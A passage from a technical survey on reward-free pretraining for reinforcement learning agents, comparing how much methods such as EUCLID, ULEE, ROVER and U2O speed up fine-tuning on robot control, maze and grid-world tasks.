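Rajeswar and colleagues suspected that the pretrained actor hurt on Jaco because it tends to carry the arm away from a rare reward. To test this, they made one version of the tasks with a larger rewarded area and another with a smaller one, keeping the maximum reward the same. The smaller the area, the more an agent lost by starting with a pretrained actor instead of a random one. This is better evidence than a comparison between Jaco and Walker, which differ in much more than how often they give reward.

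### Why the studies disagree about the actor and the critic

The planner is one possible reason the same kind of actor helps on Jaco in one study and hurts in the other. At every decision, TD-MPC compares 512 random action sequences with about 26 that its actor proposes. If the actor's proposals would move the arm away from the target, the planner can choose other actions. Without a planner, DreamerV2 carries out whatever its actor chooses. However, Rajeswar and colleagues still replaced the Jaco actor after adding a planner of their own.

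The planner can't explain the result for the critic, though. TD-MPC adds the critic's estimate to the rewards it predicts for the next five steps, so a critic that still predicts surprise distorts every plan. If anything, a bad critic should hurt EUCLID more.

A second possible explanation is the size of the rewards. On Walker and Quadruped, the task reward is at most about 1 per step, which with a discount factor of 0.99 gives a return of at most about 100. DIAYN's reward can reach 2.77 per step, for a return of up to 277. A critic pretrained on DIAYN's reward therefore overestimates almost every return when the task begins, and it takes fine-tuning steps to lower its estimates. Liu and Abbeel suspected that such a mismatch held back their APT agents. Rajeswar and colleagues also mention scale, and suggest multiplying the pretrained critic's estimates by a suitable factor.

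However, they had already normalised most of their intrinsic rewards during pretraining, and the pretrained critic still made scores worse. Normalisation keeps the rewards at a steady size but doesn't match them to a future task, so scale may still be part of the problem, though it is unlikely to be all of it. Suppose a critic trained on surprise assigns a value of 80 to an unfamiliar fall and 10 to steady walking, when the right values for the task are 5 and 90. Multiplying both estimates by the same positive number would still leave the fall valued above walking.

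Scale doesn't explain the disagreement either, since EUCLID's critic also switches from intrinsic reward to task reward. A difference between the learners is a more promising explanation. TD-MPC trains its encoder, dynamics network, reward network and critic with one combined loss. A new critic makes large errors at first, and correcting them also changes the encoder, which could undo some of its pretraining. DreamerV2 trains its critic on imagined steps, separately from the world model, so a new critic doesn't damage the world model in this way.

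EUCLID probably also corrects an old critic faster than DreamerV2 does. EUCLID raises the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, from 0.0001 in pretraining to 0.001 in fine-tuning, while DreamerV2 trains its critic at 0.00008 throughout. Learning rates for different networks aren't strictly comparable, but a twelvefold difference could matter when the whole budget is 100,000 steps.

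These explanations remain conjectures. Rajeswar and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained models and actors with and without their planner, and the planner raised the average score on every body. But they did not report how the planner changed the value of loading the old actor or critic, and neither group varied only the learning rate. The two studies also used different inputs. A pretrained world model probably helps with both learners, while the value of an old actor or critic probably depends on the rest of the system.

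### What the world model still has to learn

An agent with a good world model still needs fine-tuning. It has to learn what the task rewards, and its model may be inaccurate in the situations that matter for the task.

Rajeswar and colleagues separated these two problems by departing from URLB's rules. They gave some agents the task reward during pretraining, but only to train the network that predicts it. Curiosity still guided exploration. On Walker and Quadruped, early access to the reward made little difference after fine-tuning, so working out the task must take few steps there. On Jaco it gave an advantage, which again suggests that much of the budget goes into finding a rare reward. For this experiment, they kept the Jaco targets in one place so that the reward would be the same in both phases.

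An agent that already has a reward network can also plan before any fine-tuning. In tests with Plan2Explore, such agents scored higher overall than DreamerV2 trained from scratch for 100,000 frames. This advantage came from the pretrained model and the reward information together, and a normal pretrained agent would not have the reward information. The same planner did much better after fine-tuning for 100,000 frames, so the model still had a lot to learn.

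Rajeswar and colleagues then used trajectories from an expert agent to measure how much fine-tuning changed the model's predictions. On tasks where the predictions changed more, planning with the unadapted model tended to achieve a smaller share of the fine-tuned score (correlation −0.62, p = 0.03). Some of the fine-tuning steps apparently go into correcting the model in the region where the task takes place.

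A curiosity reward might indicate in advance where those corrections will be needed. If expert behaviour still earns a high curiosity reward after pretraining, the agent has probably not explored that part of the environment well. For Latent Bayesian Surprise, higher remaining rewards went with lower scores after fine-tuning (correlation −0.60, p = 0.04). The correlations for ICM and Plan2Explore were also negative but could be due to chance, and RND showed almost no correlation. This is weak evidence, because only one of the four methods had a p-value below 0.05, and only slightly below.

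To measure the model's errors directly, Yuan and colleagues recorded 30 episodes of expert running on Quadruped and trained several dynamics networks to predict them. The pretrained networks began with smaller errors than a new one and improved faster. After 10,000 training updates, EUCLID's multi-headed network was still better than the new one, but a pretrained network with a single prediction head was no better.

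For the single-headed network, pretraining gave an early advantage that disappeared with further training. If scores behave in the same way, pretraining will save many steps in reaching a modest target but few in reaching the best achievable score. However, prediction error is only a rough guide to scores, and a real agent would have to collect the 30 expert episodes itself.

### Keeping the exploration data

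URLB's agents discard their replay buffer before fine-tuning, although it may record much more of what they tried than the final actor does.

In *Unifying Unsupervised and Offline RL for Fast Adaptation Using World Models*, Khapun and Rosenbaum (2025) concluded from experiments on URLB that an agent gains more from the recorded exploration than from a policy pretrained without reward. Their method trains a world model on the stored trajectories, and the agent plans inside this model when given a new task. They call the model a "smart offline buffer". In the 2026 journal version, which has the same title, they word the conclusion more cautiously, saying that exploration trajectories are the primary value of unsupervised training, beyond its role in pretraining a policy.

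Both versions report adaptation ten times faster than earlier methods. This figure measures speed, unlike a fixed-budget score. But the earlier methods also adapt after pretraining, so the factor of ten doesn't compare the agent with one trained from scratch. It may also include the benefit of a planner, as EUCLID's factor of 20 does. The conclusion about data fits the other experiments well, since the world model is the part of the agent that stores what it learned about the environment from the data.

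An agent can also reuse old experience more directly. *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration* (Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced SUPE, a method that uses the same reward-free data twice.

1. Before the task, SUPE cuts recorded trajectories into segments of four steps. One network compresses each segment into a skill vector, and another learns to reproduce the segment's actions from that vector.
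2. SUPE freezes these skills. A new high-level actor then learns the task by choosing a skill every four steps.
3. Each old segment becomes a training example for this actor. The skill vector serves as the action, and SUPE fills in an estimated reward plus a bonus for novelty.
4. The high-level actor and its critic train on batches that are half old and half new experience.

The novelty bonus comes from RND, whose predictor trains only on the new experience. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches a hidden goal, and SUPE multiplies the novelty score by 8 to get the bonus. An old segment in a corridor the agent has recently visited might have a novelty score of 0.01, so its reward is −0.92. An old segment in a corridor the agent hasn't visited during the task might have a score of 0.05, so its reward is −0.6. The actor therefore learns to head for the second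 corridor, and the old segments contain examples of how to move there.

Wilcoxson and colleagues compared SUPE with agents that used the data only once, on 42 tasks with rare rewards. One baseline learned skills from the data and then discarded it, while another kept the data but learned no skills. SUPE roughly matched or beat these earlier methods in seven of eight domains. The exception was a task in which a four-legged robot pushes a football, where a different way of learning skills worked better. In the two largest mazes for a simulated humanoid, only SUPE had any success.

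They also counted how many steps a four-legged robot took to first reach the goal in three mazes. SUPE was faster than every baseline in all three. This directly measures the steps saved in finding the reward, but an agent may still need many more to learn to return reliably. SUPE did much worse without the novelty bonus, so the old data helped partly by directing the search.

SUPE's data came from existing datasets, many of them recorded from capable agents moving purposefully. Curiosity produces less orderly trajectories, and skills learned from four-step segments of them might be poor. The experiments show that data and skills can help more together than separately, but not how much a URLB agent would gain by keeping its own buffer.

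Old data can also fail to help. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data* (2025), on many tasks, fine-tuning alone did not make a world model pretrained on reward-free data speed up learning. The paper attributes this to the difference between the old data and what the agent encounters during the task. URLB largely avoids this problem because its agents pretrain with the same body, and in almost the same environment, as in the later task.

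### Choosing a skill

An agent with many skills has to choose which one to fine-tune. CIC and URLB's other skill agents do this in their first 4,000 fine-tuning steps. That is only 4% of the budget, but the choice determines which behaviour the actor starts from.

It also allows very few trials. On Walker and Quadruped, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so 4,000 steps are enough to try four skills for one episode each. If DIAYN tried four of its 16 skills at random, it would have a 25% chance of trying the best one. Each CIC skill is a vector of 64 continuous numbers, so four trials cover almost none of the possibilities.

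APS can use the same steps more efficiently. It describes each state with ten features and treats the task reward as a weighted sum of them. The ten weights form the skill vector, which the agent can estimate by linear regression on the rewards from the first episodes. Every step then provides information about all skills. If the agent finds no reward in those episodes, as may happen on Jaco, it cannot estimate the weights this way.

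EUCLID's four prediction heads, one from each quarter of pretraining, offer a rare look at how much a choice of this kind changes. Yuan and colleagues report the score of each before fine-tuning:

| Task | First 500,000 steps | Second | Third | Fourth | EUCLID after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Flip | 267 | 266 | 183 | 268 | 969 |
| Walker Run | 66 | 105 | 109 | 100 | 770 |
| Walker Stand | 419 | 408 | 388 | 422 | 985 |
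| Walker Walk | 178 | 239 | 218 | 186 | 972 |
| Quadruped Jump | 296 | 324 | 242 | 369 | 858 |
| Quadruped Run | 215 | 233 | 138 | 228 | 735 |

Choosing the best head instead of a random one raises the starting score on every task, from 3% on Walker Stand to 20% on Quadruped Jump. On Quadruped Run, the best head starts 95 points above the worst, but fine-tuning then adds about 500 points.

After fine-tuning, four heads score higher than one by 0.3 percentage points on Walker, 4.5 on Quadruped and 6.4 on Jaco. These gains combine the benefit of choosing with that of more specialised models. Laskin and colleagues expected skill methods in particular to need better fine-tuning than URLB's simple procedure. One alternative is SUPE's high-level actor, which can combine several skills within an episode. But the skills stay frozen, so the agent can't improve one it learned badly in pretraining.

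### When longer pretraining hurts

Laskin and colleagues tested whether longer pretraining makes fine-tuning faster, as one would expect. They fine-tuned snapshots taken between 100,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and drew a curve for each combination of three method families, three bodies and two kinds of input. Nine of the 18 curves stayed flat or fell. Laskin and colleagues call this lack of improvement potentially the biggest drawback of current methods.

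URLB's task scores show how much the effect of longer pretraining depends on the agent's body. The next table compares three methods after short and long pretraining. In every case, DDPG learns from states and fine-tuning lasts 100,000 steps.

| Pretraining method | Walker: 100,000 steps | Walker: 2 million | Quadruped: 100,000 steps | Quadruped: 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 78.5% | 72.5% | 32.0% | 75.4% |
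| APT | 77.8% | 68.5% | 34.1% | 52.0% |
| DIAYN | 54.1% | 58.4% | 27.6% | 58.9% |

Training from scratch gives 69.1% on Walker and 28.3% on Quadruped. On Walker, 100,000 steps of Disagreement pretraining add about 9 points, while 2 million steps add only 3. APT's gain disappears. On some tasks, the decline is too large to be chance. Disagreement's score on Walker Walk, for example, falls from 911 ± 14 to 782 ± 33, a gap of 3.6 standard errors.

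On Quadruped, all three methods do better after long pretraining, probably because this body takes longer to control, so after 100,000 steps most agents have learned little that fine-tuning can use. APS is an exception, with 65.6% after the short phase. Disagreement's steep rise is uncertain, because when Laskin and colleagues repeated the experiments, its score on Quadruped Walk after 2 million steps was 293, hardly more than the 265 it reached after 100,000 steps in the first set.

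Yuan and colleagues pretrained a policy on the Jaco arm and used snapshots from 100,000, 500,000 and 2 million steps as starting points for the same task. The snapshot from 500,000 steps helped more than the one from 2 million. They found that each snapshot covered a different region, and that the one from 500,000 steps happened to move around the area with the target.

Yuan and colleagues call this a mismatch between the pretrained policy and the task. With a target elsewhere, a snapshot other than the one at 500,000 steps could have worked best. The user can't know during pretraining when to stop, because the task doesn't exist yet.

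The policy drifts because the intrinsic reward keeps changing. Suppose the left side of the table earns a novelty reward of 1 at first and the right side earns 0.8. The arm goes left until the reward there has dropped to 0.1, and then the best policy is to go right. As the actor learns to go right, it overwrites the movements that took it left. In URLB's experiments on states, the buffer adds to the problem because it holds a million steps, so by the end of a 2-million-step run it has lost the first half of the agent's experience.

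A world model learns from a more stable target, because changes in the intrinsic reward don't make its old predictions wrong. If a push on a joint moves the arm three degrees to the left, it still does so after the intrinsic reward for exploring the left side has faded. New experience therefore adds to what the model has learned, though the model can still forget a region that disappears from its training data.

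Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, called loss of plasticity, which would make scores fall even if the pretrained behaviour suited the task. A mismatch between behaviour and task suggests using an earlier snapshot, while lost plasticity suggests using fresh or partly reset networks. URLB's results fit a mismatch somewhat better, because Quadruped agents go through the same number of pretraining steps as Walker agents, yet their scores rise. Quadruped agents could still be losing plasticity if the benefit of pretraining outweighs the loss, and these experiments did not measure that loss separately.

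### Longer pretraining with a world model

The evidence that longer pretraining brings steadier gains comes from the two learners with world models, DreamerV2 and EUCLID. Rajeswar and colleagues compared snapshots taken at up to 2 million frames of pretraining. The overall scores of all three families of methods rose with DreamerV2, while with DrQ-v2 only the curiosity methods improved, and only slightly. Yuan and colleagues pretrained EUCLID for 100,000, 500,000 and 2 million steps, and it improved on most tasks as pretraining lengthened. It beat random initialisation in every case except Quadruped after 100,000 steps. A model trained on too little data from a complicated body may give the planner inaccurate predictions.

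Rajeswar and colleagues continued pretraining to 5 million frames with their full method. Scores rose overall, especially up to 4 million frames. Between 4 and 5 million, most levelled off or rose a little further, but Plan2Explore dropped slightly on Walker, as did APS on Jaco. These drops could be chance, since some results used as few as three seeds.

The longer runs also used a replay buffer large enough to hold all 5 million frames, so no early experience was discarded. A smaller buffer might have led to more forgetting. The full method also discards the critic and, on Jaco, the actor, which are the networks most exposed to drift. The steady gains are therefore evidence for the combination of a world model, a complete record of the exploration and selective loading of the pretrained networks.

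## Tests in other domains and over longer training

URLB's fine-tuning phase is too short to show whether a pretrained agent keeps any lead over one trained from scratch. Experiments in grid worlds, mazes and video games test whether such a lead lasts and whether it appears beyond URLB's three simulated bodies.

### A billion steps in grid worlds

Some of the longest fine-tuning runs use XLand-MiniGrid, a large collection of small puzzles. The agent moves around a 13-by-13 grid divided into four or six rooms and sees only a 5-by-5 patch. Each puzzle has a goal, such as holding a certain object or placing one object beside another, and the agent has 256 steps to achieve it. In harder puzzles, it may first have to trigger one or two rules, such as one that turns a ball into a key when the agent picks up the ball. Other rules lead to dead ends. The agent doesn't know the goal and gets no reward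 until it succeeds. Success at step $t$ gives a reward of $1-0.9\,t/256$, so an agent that succeeds at step 64 receives 0.775.

Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, pretrained agents for these puzzles with a method called ULEE. Its main policy keeps its memory from one attempt at a puzzle to the next, so it can improve over about 20 attempts without any change to its weights. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning. During pretraining there is no task reward, so ULEE has to give the main policy goals to practise on:

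1. A second policy, the goal-search policy, explores a new grid for two episodes. ULEE records every 15th state as a candidate goal. By default, a goal specifies how many objects of each kind the grid should contain, which the agent can change by triggering rules.
2. A network called the difficulty predictor estimates how often the main policy would still fail to reach each candidate after practising. If the policy succeeds in $c$ of its last five attempts, the difficulty is $1-c/5$. Two successes give a difficulty of 0.6.
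3. ULEE picks a random candidate with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. This rules out goals that the policy would almost always or almost never reach.
4. The main policy practises on the chosen goal for 5,120 steps and earns a reward whenever it succeeds.
5. Its actual failure rate becomes a training example for the difficulty predictor.
6. The goal-search policy trains for three more episodes. Its reward is the predicted difficulty of the states it visits, so it learns to find harder goals as the main policy improves.

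A curiosity reward shrinks as the agent learns, but ULEE replaces goals that have become easy. ULEE's pretraining took 5 billion steps for the main policy and another 1.25 billion for the goal search, which uses five 256-step episodes for every 5,120 steps of practice.

For fine-tuning, Pappalardo drew 2,048 puzzles that the agent had never seen and trained one policy on all of them for up to 1 billion steps, or about 490,000 per puzzle. Pappalardo compared ULEE's policy with a DIAYN policy pretrained for 5 billion steps and with two policies trained from scratch, one of which received RND's novelty bonus on top of the task reward. All four learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that updates the policy only on fresh experience.

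DIAYN gave a slight early advantage over training from scratch in some of the three sets of puzzles, but the advantage soon disappeared. ULEE's policy stayed ahead for the whole billion steps, on average and on the harder puzzles. In the two harder sets, every other agent solved at most 60% of the puzzles. Where ULEE solved more than that, training from scratch had not caught up after a billion steps, so the curves give only a lower limit on the steps saved.

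DIAYN's early advantage also required steps that the learning curves leave out. Before fine-tuning, Pappalardo tried each of its ten skills for ten episodes in every puzzle, which could take up to 52 million steps.

Some of ULEE's advantage over the agents trained from scratch may come from its inputs rather than its pretraining. Pappalardo lists past actions and rewards as inputs only for the meta-learned policies, so the PPO agents trained from scratch probably lacked them. An agent that remembers which of its earlier attempts earned a reward can more easily work out an unstated goal.

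Another of Pappalardo's experiments compares ULEE with a fairer baseline, a meta-learning agent that has the same memory and inputs but no pretraining. Both agents trained with the task reward on a pool of about 900,000 puzzles for up to 5 billion steps. The pretrained agent earned higher returns on unseen puzzles throughout training, so memory alone doesn't explain its advantage. The advantage also lasted far longer than URLB's 100,000 steps.

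ULEE also depends on a good definition of a goal. Object counts suit these puzzles because many of the rules replace one object with another. When Pappalardo defined a goal as the exact arrangement of the grid, including the agent's position, ULEE adapted less well to new puzzles.

On other grid tasks, with different layouts, which definition worked better depended on the task. On a task that requires unlocking a door, ULEE with object counts scored 0.75 and DIAYN, also with object counts, scored 0.01. In a large empty room with a random starting position, DIAYN with exact arrangements scored 0.59 and ULEE with object counts scored 0.17, though the runs varied widely. Agents apparently learn skills useful for keys and doors by practicing with objects, and skills useful for crossing a room by practicing with positions.

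### Goals that are hard to find

In these puzzles, an agent learns nothing about the task until it first succeeds. Suppose, for example, that a random agent reaches the goal in one episode out of 1,000 and a pretrained agent in one out of 20. If episodes last 300 steps, the random agent needs 300,000 steps on average to reach the goal once, and the pretrained agent needs 6,000. If both then need another 200,000 steps to learn to reach it reliably, pretraining reduces the total from 500,000 steps to 206,000, a factor of 2.4.

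The lead stays at 294,000 steps in this example, but the speedup factor shrinks as the target rises because both agents need the same further training. If a random agent already found the goal in half of its episodes, better exploration could save only about 300 steps.

Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, tried to improve the odds of finding a distant goal. Their method, ROVER, measures the coverage of a single policy rather than of pretraining as a whole, so that the final actor doesn't stay in one region. If $d(x)$ is the share of its time that the policy spends in state $x$, with later steps counting for less, then in the simplest case ROVER minimizes

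$$\sum_x d(x)^2$$

This is the probability that two randomly chosen visits are to the same state. If each room counts as one state, a policy that divides its time equally among four rooms scores $4\times0.25^2=0.25$. One that spends 70% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others scores 0.52.

ROVER computes these visits from a learned model of the environment. The model has no information about places missing from its data, and the formula could wrongly score this gap as good coverage. ROVER therefore assigns unknown outcomes to an imaginary "sink" state and penalizes time spent there. Pratticò and colleagues tested the sink under harsh conditions, fitting the model only to the latest batch of data. Without the sink, the policy repeatedly stopped visiting rooms and then rediscovered them.

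They also pretrained several methods for 250,000 steps in a U-shaped maze and measured what share of the maze each final policy visited in 50 trajectories:

| Policy | Learning from states | Learning from pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 76% | 76% |
| ROVER | 83% | 81% |
| CIC | 82% | 20% |
| APT | 65% | 65% |
| SMM | 60% | 25% |
| RND | 48% | 24% |

Most of the pretrained policies covered less of the maze than random actions did. An agent that starts fine-tuning from one of them might therefore take longer to find a goal than an agent with no pretraining. ROVER covered 83 ± 5% of the maze from states, which is within the spread of the random policy's 76 ± 12%, so even its advantage over random actions is uncertain.

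ROVER's advantage is clearer when narrow corridors connect the rooms. Pratticò and colleagues fine-tuned policies in a grid with two 7-by-7 rooms and a one-cell passage between them. The agent received −1 per step until it reached the goal. The base learner was DDPG, adapted to four discrete actions. With five random seeds, ROVER's policy learned faster than DDPG from scratch and faster than policies pretrained with RND, SMM, APT or CIC.

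In a longer maze with five rooms, DDPG from scratch learned much more slowly when the goal was farther away, but after ROVER pretraining the distance made little difference. The contrast arises because an agent that moves back and forth at random typically needs on the order of $L^2$ steps to travel a distance $L$, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the search time. Each state had its own label in this test, so the agent did not have to learn to process images, and the saving must have come from the pretrained behaviour.

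When agents learned from images, DDPG trained from scratch made no progress in the two-room maze with the goal in the second room, but it learned the task when it started with ROVER's pretrained policy and encoder. ROVER also sped up Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another actor-critic algorithm. These results don't show how much of the benefit came from the encoder and how much from the policy. Pratticò and colleagues also report learning curves rather than a number of steps saved.

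In the five-room maze with labelled states, ROVER needed only about 7,800 pretraining steps to learn a policy that visited at least 95% of the states within 20 episodes. But this maze has just 109 states, and Pratticò and colleagues designed these mazes to expose the weaknesses that ROVER addresses. The mazes are therefore a better test of the explanation than of how much ROVER would save elsewhere.

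### Grid worlds with different learners

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, tested another way to prepare an agent for unknown goals. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions have on what happens next:

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(s';a\mid s)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the action $a$ and the next state $s'$, and the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities $p(a)$. If each action's outcome is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in one step. An agent in the middle of a room that can wait or move in four directions has five possible next positions, which gives $\log_2 5=2.32$ bits. In a corner it has three, which gives 1.58 bits.

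Schneider and colleagues extended this to longer sequences of actions. Looking one step ahead reveals little about the layout, but over 32 steps the agent could reach most of their grid from almost anywhere, so nearly every position looked equally good. They therefore summed empowerment over many horizons, weighting each horizon $k$ by $0.95^k$ so that longer horizons count less. The pretrained policy moves towards positions that keep many options open, which presumably puts it within reach of more goals.

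The benefit depended on the fine-tuning algorithm. Pretraining clearly sped up REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts the policy after complete episodes. The gain was smaller for an actor-critic method and unclear for PPO. Schneider and colleagues suggest that empowerment makes learning less noisy, which PPO already does in other ways. But a deep Q-network (DQN), which also learns from a running estimate of future reward, learned faster after pretraining and reached better final scores, so noise reduction is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

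The inputs and tasks also differed between the algorithms. REINFORCE and the actor-critic method received the agent's position as a simple code and trained on one goal at a time, with 835 fine-tuning runs each. PPO and DQN received images that showed the goal, which changed between episodes. The results are consistent with stronger learners gaining less from pretraining, but the different inputs and tasks could also explain them.

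This form of pretraining also uses information that a URLB agent lacks. Schneider and colleagues calculated the empowerment of every state from the grid's dynamics, so the agent didn't have to discover which positions offered the most options.

### Pretraining from recorded data

All of these agents act in the environment during pretraining. Other methods pretrain on a fixed dataset and don't act until fine-tuning begins. Their pretraining uses no new environment steps, but someone had to collect the data, and the agent can't seek out unfamiliar parts of the environment. However, the data may contain useful behaviour that an exploring agent would have to discover for itself, such as a robot walking from place to place.

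Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, pretrained agents in this way and then compared their learning speed with training from scratch. Their method builds on the successor measure, $M(x\mid s,a)$, which describes where an agent will spend its time after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Here $x$ is a future state together with the action taken there. Up to a constant factor, the value of the action is

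$$Q(s,a)=\sum_x M(x\mid s,a)\,r(x)$$

Suppose an action leads the agent to spend 30% of its future time beside a door and 70% beside a window, with later steps counting for less. If the agent earns a reward of 1 only beside the door, the action's value is 0.3. If the reward moves to the window, the value becomes 0.7, and the agent doesn't have to relearn how its actions affect where it goes.

Forward-backward methods learn this measure with two networks, $F$ and $B$, whose outputs satisfy

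$$F(s,a)^\top B(x)\approx \frac{M(x\mid s,a)}{\rho(x)}$$

where $\rho(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs in the data. For a new task, the agent averages $B(x)\,r(x)$ over some examples with known rewards. This gives a task vector $w_r$, and $F(s,a)^\top w_r$ then estimates the value of an action. The policy takes the task vector as an input, so it can attempt the task before any fine-tuning.

In the original method, $F$ describes the future under a policy that depends on $F$. Zheng and colleagues found that this circular training did not converge to the right answer even in a problem with three states. In their one-step version, $F$ describes the future under the fixed policy that collected the data, and the method then improves on that policy once. This makes training more stable, but one improvement may not produce the best policy, so fine-tuning may still have to improve it.

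After pretraining, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on two tasks. The dataset for Quadruped Jump contained 5 million steps collected by an RND agent, and the dataset for a robotic arm that had to open a drawer and a window contained 1 million steps from a skilled but noisy policy. The base learner was TD3, an improved version of DDPG, and fine-tuning lasted 1 million steps. They report that pretraining made learning 2.25 times as sample-efficient as training TD3 from scratch.

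At that rate, if TD3 needed 900,000 steps from scratch, the pretrained agent would need 400,000. However, the pretrained agent also used 100,000 steps with known rewards to compute its task vector. Including them brings its total to 500,000 and reduces the factor to 1.8.

The figure is also imprecise, since Zheng and colleagues measured performance only every 100,000 steps and don't say which score they used as the target. The agent trained from scratch had caught up by the end of the million steps, so pretraining sped up learning but didn't improve final performance.

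### Is it better to leave out the reward?

If the task is known in advance, an agent can also pretrain on the recorded data with the task reward. Kim, Park and Levine (2024), in *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two options. Their approach, U2O, usually pretrains with a method called HILP, which learns an encoding $\xi$ in which the distance between two states matches the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. It then rewards a policy with skill vector $w$ for moving in the direction of $w$:

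$$r=(\xi(s')-\xi(s))^\top w$$

With $w=(1,0)$, a step from $(2,3)$ to $(2.8,3.1)$ earns 0.8. Training on many random directions produces a policy with many skills.

Before fine-tuning, U2O chooses the skill whose reward best matches the task. For URLB-style robots, Kim and colleagues chose it using about 10,000 labelled steps out of 5 million. In the mazes, they gave the agent the goal's position and converted it into a skill vector, so U2O, unlike ROVER, didn't have to search for an unknown goal.

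The next table shows scores on tasks where a four-legged robot crosses a maze or a robotic arm completes four subtasks in a kitchen. The agents in all three columns use the same base learner, Implicit Q-Learning (IQL). The agent without pretraining began fine-tuning with the recorded data in its replay buffer. For the others, the table gives scores before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lasted 1 million steps in the mazes and 500,000 in the kitchen.

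| Task and dataset | Recorded data, no pretraining | Pretraining with task reward | Reward-free pretraining (U2O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest maze, diverse data | 4 | 13 → 29 | 22 → 54 |
| Largest maze, play data | 5 | 17 → 29 | 17 → 58 |
| Large maze, diverse data | 71 | 40 → 59 | 11 → 95 |
| Large maze, play data | 56 | 41 → 51 | 14 → 88 |
| Kitchen, partial data | 74 | 40 → 60 | 48 → 75 |
| Kitchen, mixed data | 61 | 48 → 48 | 48 → 74 |

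In the large maze, the reward-free agent starts well behind the agent that pretrained on the task reward but finishes far ahead, so an early lead doesn't reliably show which agent will learn faster. Kim and colleagues attribute this to better features in the critic, because learning many artificial tasks keeps the network from representing different situations as nearly the same.

With partial kitchen data, however, U2O scores only one point more than the agent without pretraining. In the large maze, its lead is also smaller over more specialized methods. RLPD, which uses the recorded data without pretraining, scores 94 with the diverse data, and U2O scores 95. In the largest maze, RLPD scores 0 with both datasets and U2O scores 54 and 58, so pretraining seems to matter most when the robot has to travel farthest. Kim and colleagues took many of the baseline scores from earlier papers, so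 differences of a few points mean little.

The type of data also matters. When the data contained only recordings of expert behaviour, pretraining with and without the task reward gave nearly the same results. Such data contains few different behaviours, so a reward-free method has less to learn.

In U2O's tests on Walker and a maze, transferring the pretrained critic helped more than transferring the actor, though both mattered. For tasks with frequent rewards, Kim and colleagues rescaled the task reward to match the average and spread of the intrinsic reward. Without this step, performance dropped at the start of fine-tuning and ended lower on Walker Run and Cheetah Run. A mismatch in reward scale therefore seems to be one reason a pretrained critic can hurt performance, as Rajeswar and colleagues suspected.

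### Video games, changed physics and real robots

Atari games were an early test of whether pretraining works outside robot control. Liu and Abbeel pretrained APT for 250 million steps without the game score, then fine-tuned it with the score for 100,000 steps. It reached human-level scores on 12 games. SPR, an agent also trained for 100,000 steps but from scratch, performed about as well overall and much better on some games, including *Kangaroo* and *Road Runner*. The two agents used different learners, so this comparison can't show how many steps pretraining saved APT, but it does show that even very long pretraining doesn't guarantee an advantage over a good learner trained from scratch.

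Rajeswar and colleagues also tested their pretrained DreamerV2 agent with physics that changed between pretraining and fine-tuning. After 100,000 frames of fine-tuning, it matched agents that had 10 or 20 times as much task data in some settings, but not in others. A pretrained world model can still be useful when the physics changes, but the agent has to use some of its task steps to correct the model, so the saving depends on how much of the model is still accurate.

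Saving steps would be especially valuable on a physical robot, where at 20 decisions per second, 2 million steps take about 28 hours and 100,000 take 83 minutes. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, transferred reward-free pretraining to a real four-legged robot. Their method, FB-MEBE, combines forward-backward learning with exploration that seeks varied behaviour, and uses an additional critic to encourage natural, physically plausible movement.

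The resulting policies worked on the robot without further fine-tuning, which is good evidence that reward-free pretraining can produce behaviour that transfers to hardware. The result doesn't measure a saving in fine-tuning steps, because there was no fine-tuning on the robot to compare with training from scratch. The learning curves for ULEE, ROVER, U2O and one-step forward-backward learning all come from simulated environments.

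### Which conditions favour a large saving

The clearest savings occur on tasks where exploration is hard, but a rare reward does not guarantee them. DIAYN's early lead disappeared in puzzles that reward only success, and several policies in the U-shaped maze explored less than random actions did. To save steps, pretraining has to make the agent more likely to reach the rewarded states. If it leads the agent elsewhere, a rare reward makes the problem worse, as Rajeswar and colleagues found with the pretrained actor on Jaco.

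ROVER's two-room test suggests that when agents learn from pixels, a pretrained policy and encoder can determine whether DDPG learns at all. In the U-shaped maze, however, CIC's coverage fell from 82% with states to 20% with pixels. An agent that learns poor features from images may explore badly as a result.

Pretraining can save many steps without improving the final result, as on Zheng and colleagues' two tasks, where training from scratch eventually succeeds. The saving may be much larger on tasks like the hardest grid puzzles, but it can't be calculated because training from scratch never solves them within the budget.

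The studies differ too much for their results to be averaged:

| Method and environment | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Comparison without pretraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULEE, grid puzzles | 6.25 billion steps | Up to 1 billion steps on 2,048 puzzles | PPO, with and without RND | Lead lasts to the end |
| DIAYN, grid puzzles | 5 billion steps | Same as ULEE | Same as ULEE | Slight early lead in some sets, soon gone |
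| ROVER, small mazes | About 7,800 steps to cover five rooms | DDPG or SAC, five seeds | Same learners | Faster learning, especially for distant goals |
| Empowerment, grid world | Reward calculated from the grid | 835 runs each for REINFORCE and actor-critic; PPO and DQN on changing goals | Same learners | Clear gain for REINFORCE, none clear for PPO |
| One-step forward-backward, two robot tasks | 5 million or 1 million recorded steps | 1 million steps, after 100,000 labelled steps | TD3 | 2.25 times the sample efficiency, same final performance |
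| U2O, mazes and kitchen | Fixed datasets, 500,000 to 1 million updates | 500,000 to 1 million steps | IQL with the recorded data | Gains of 1 to 53 points |
| APT, Atari | 250 million steps | 100,000 steps | SPR, a different learner | Similar overall, worse on some games |
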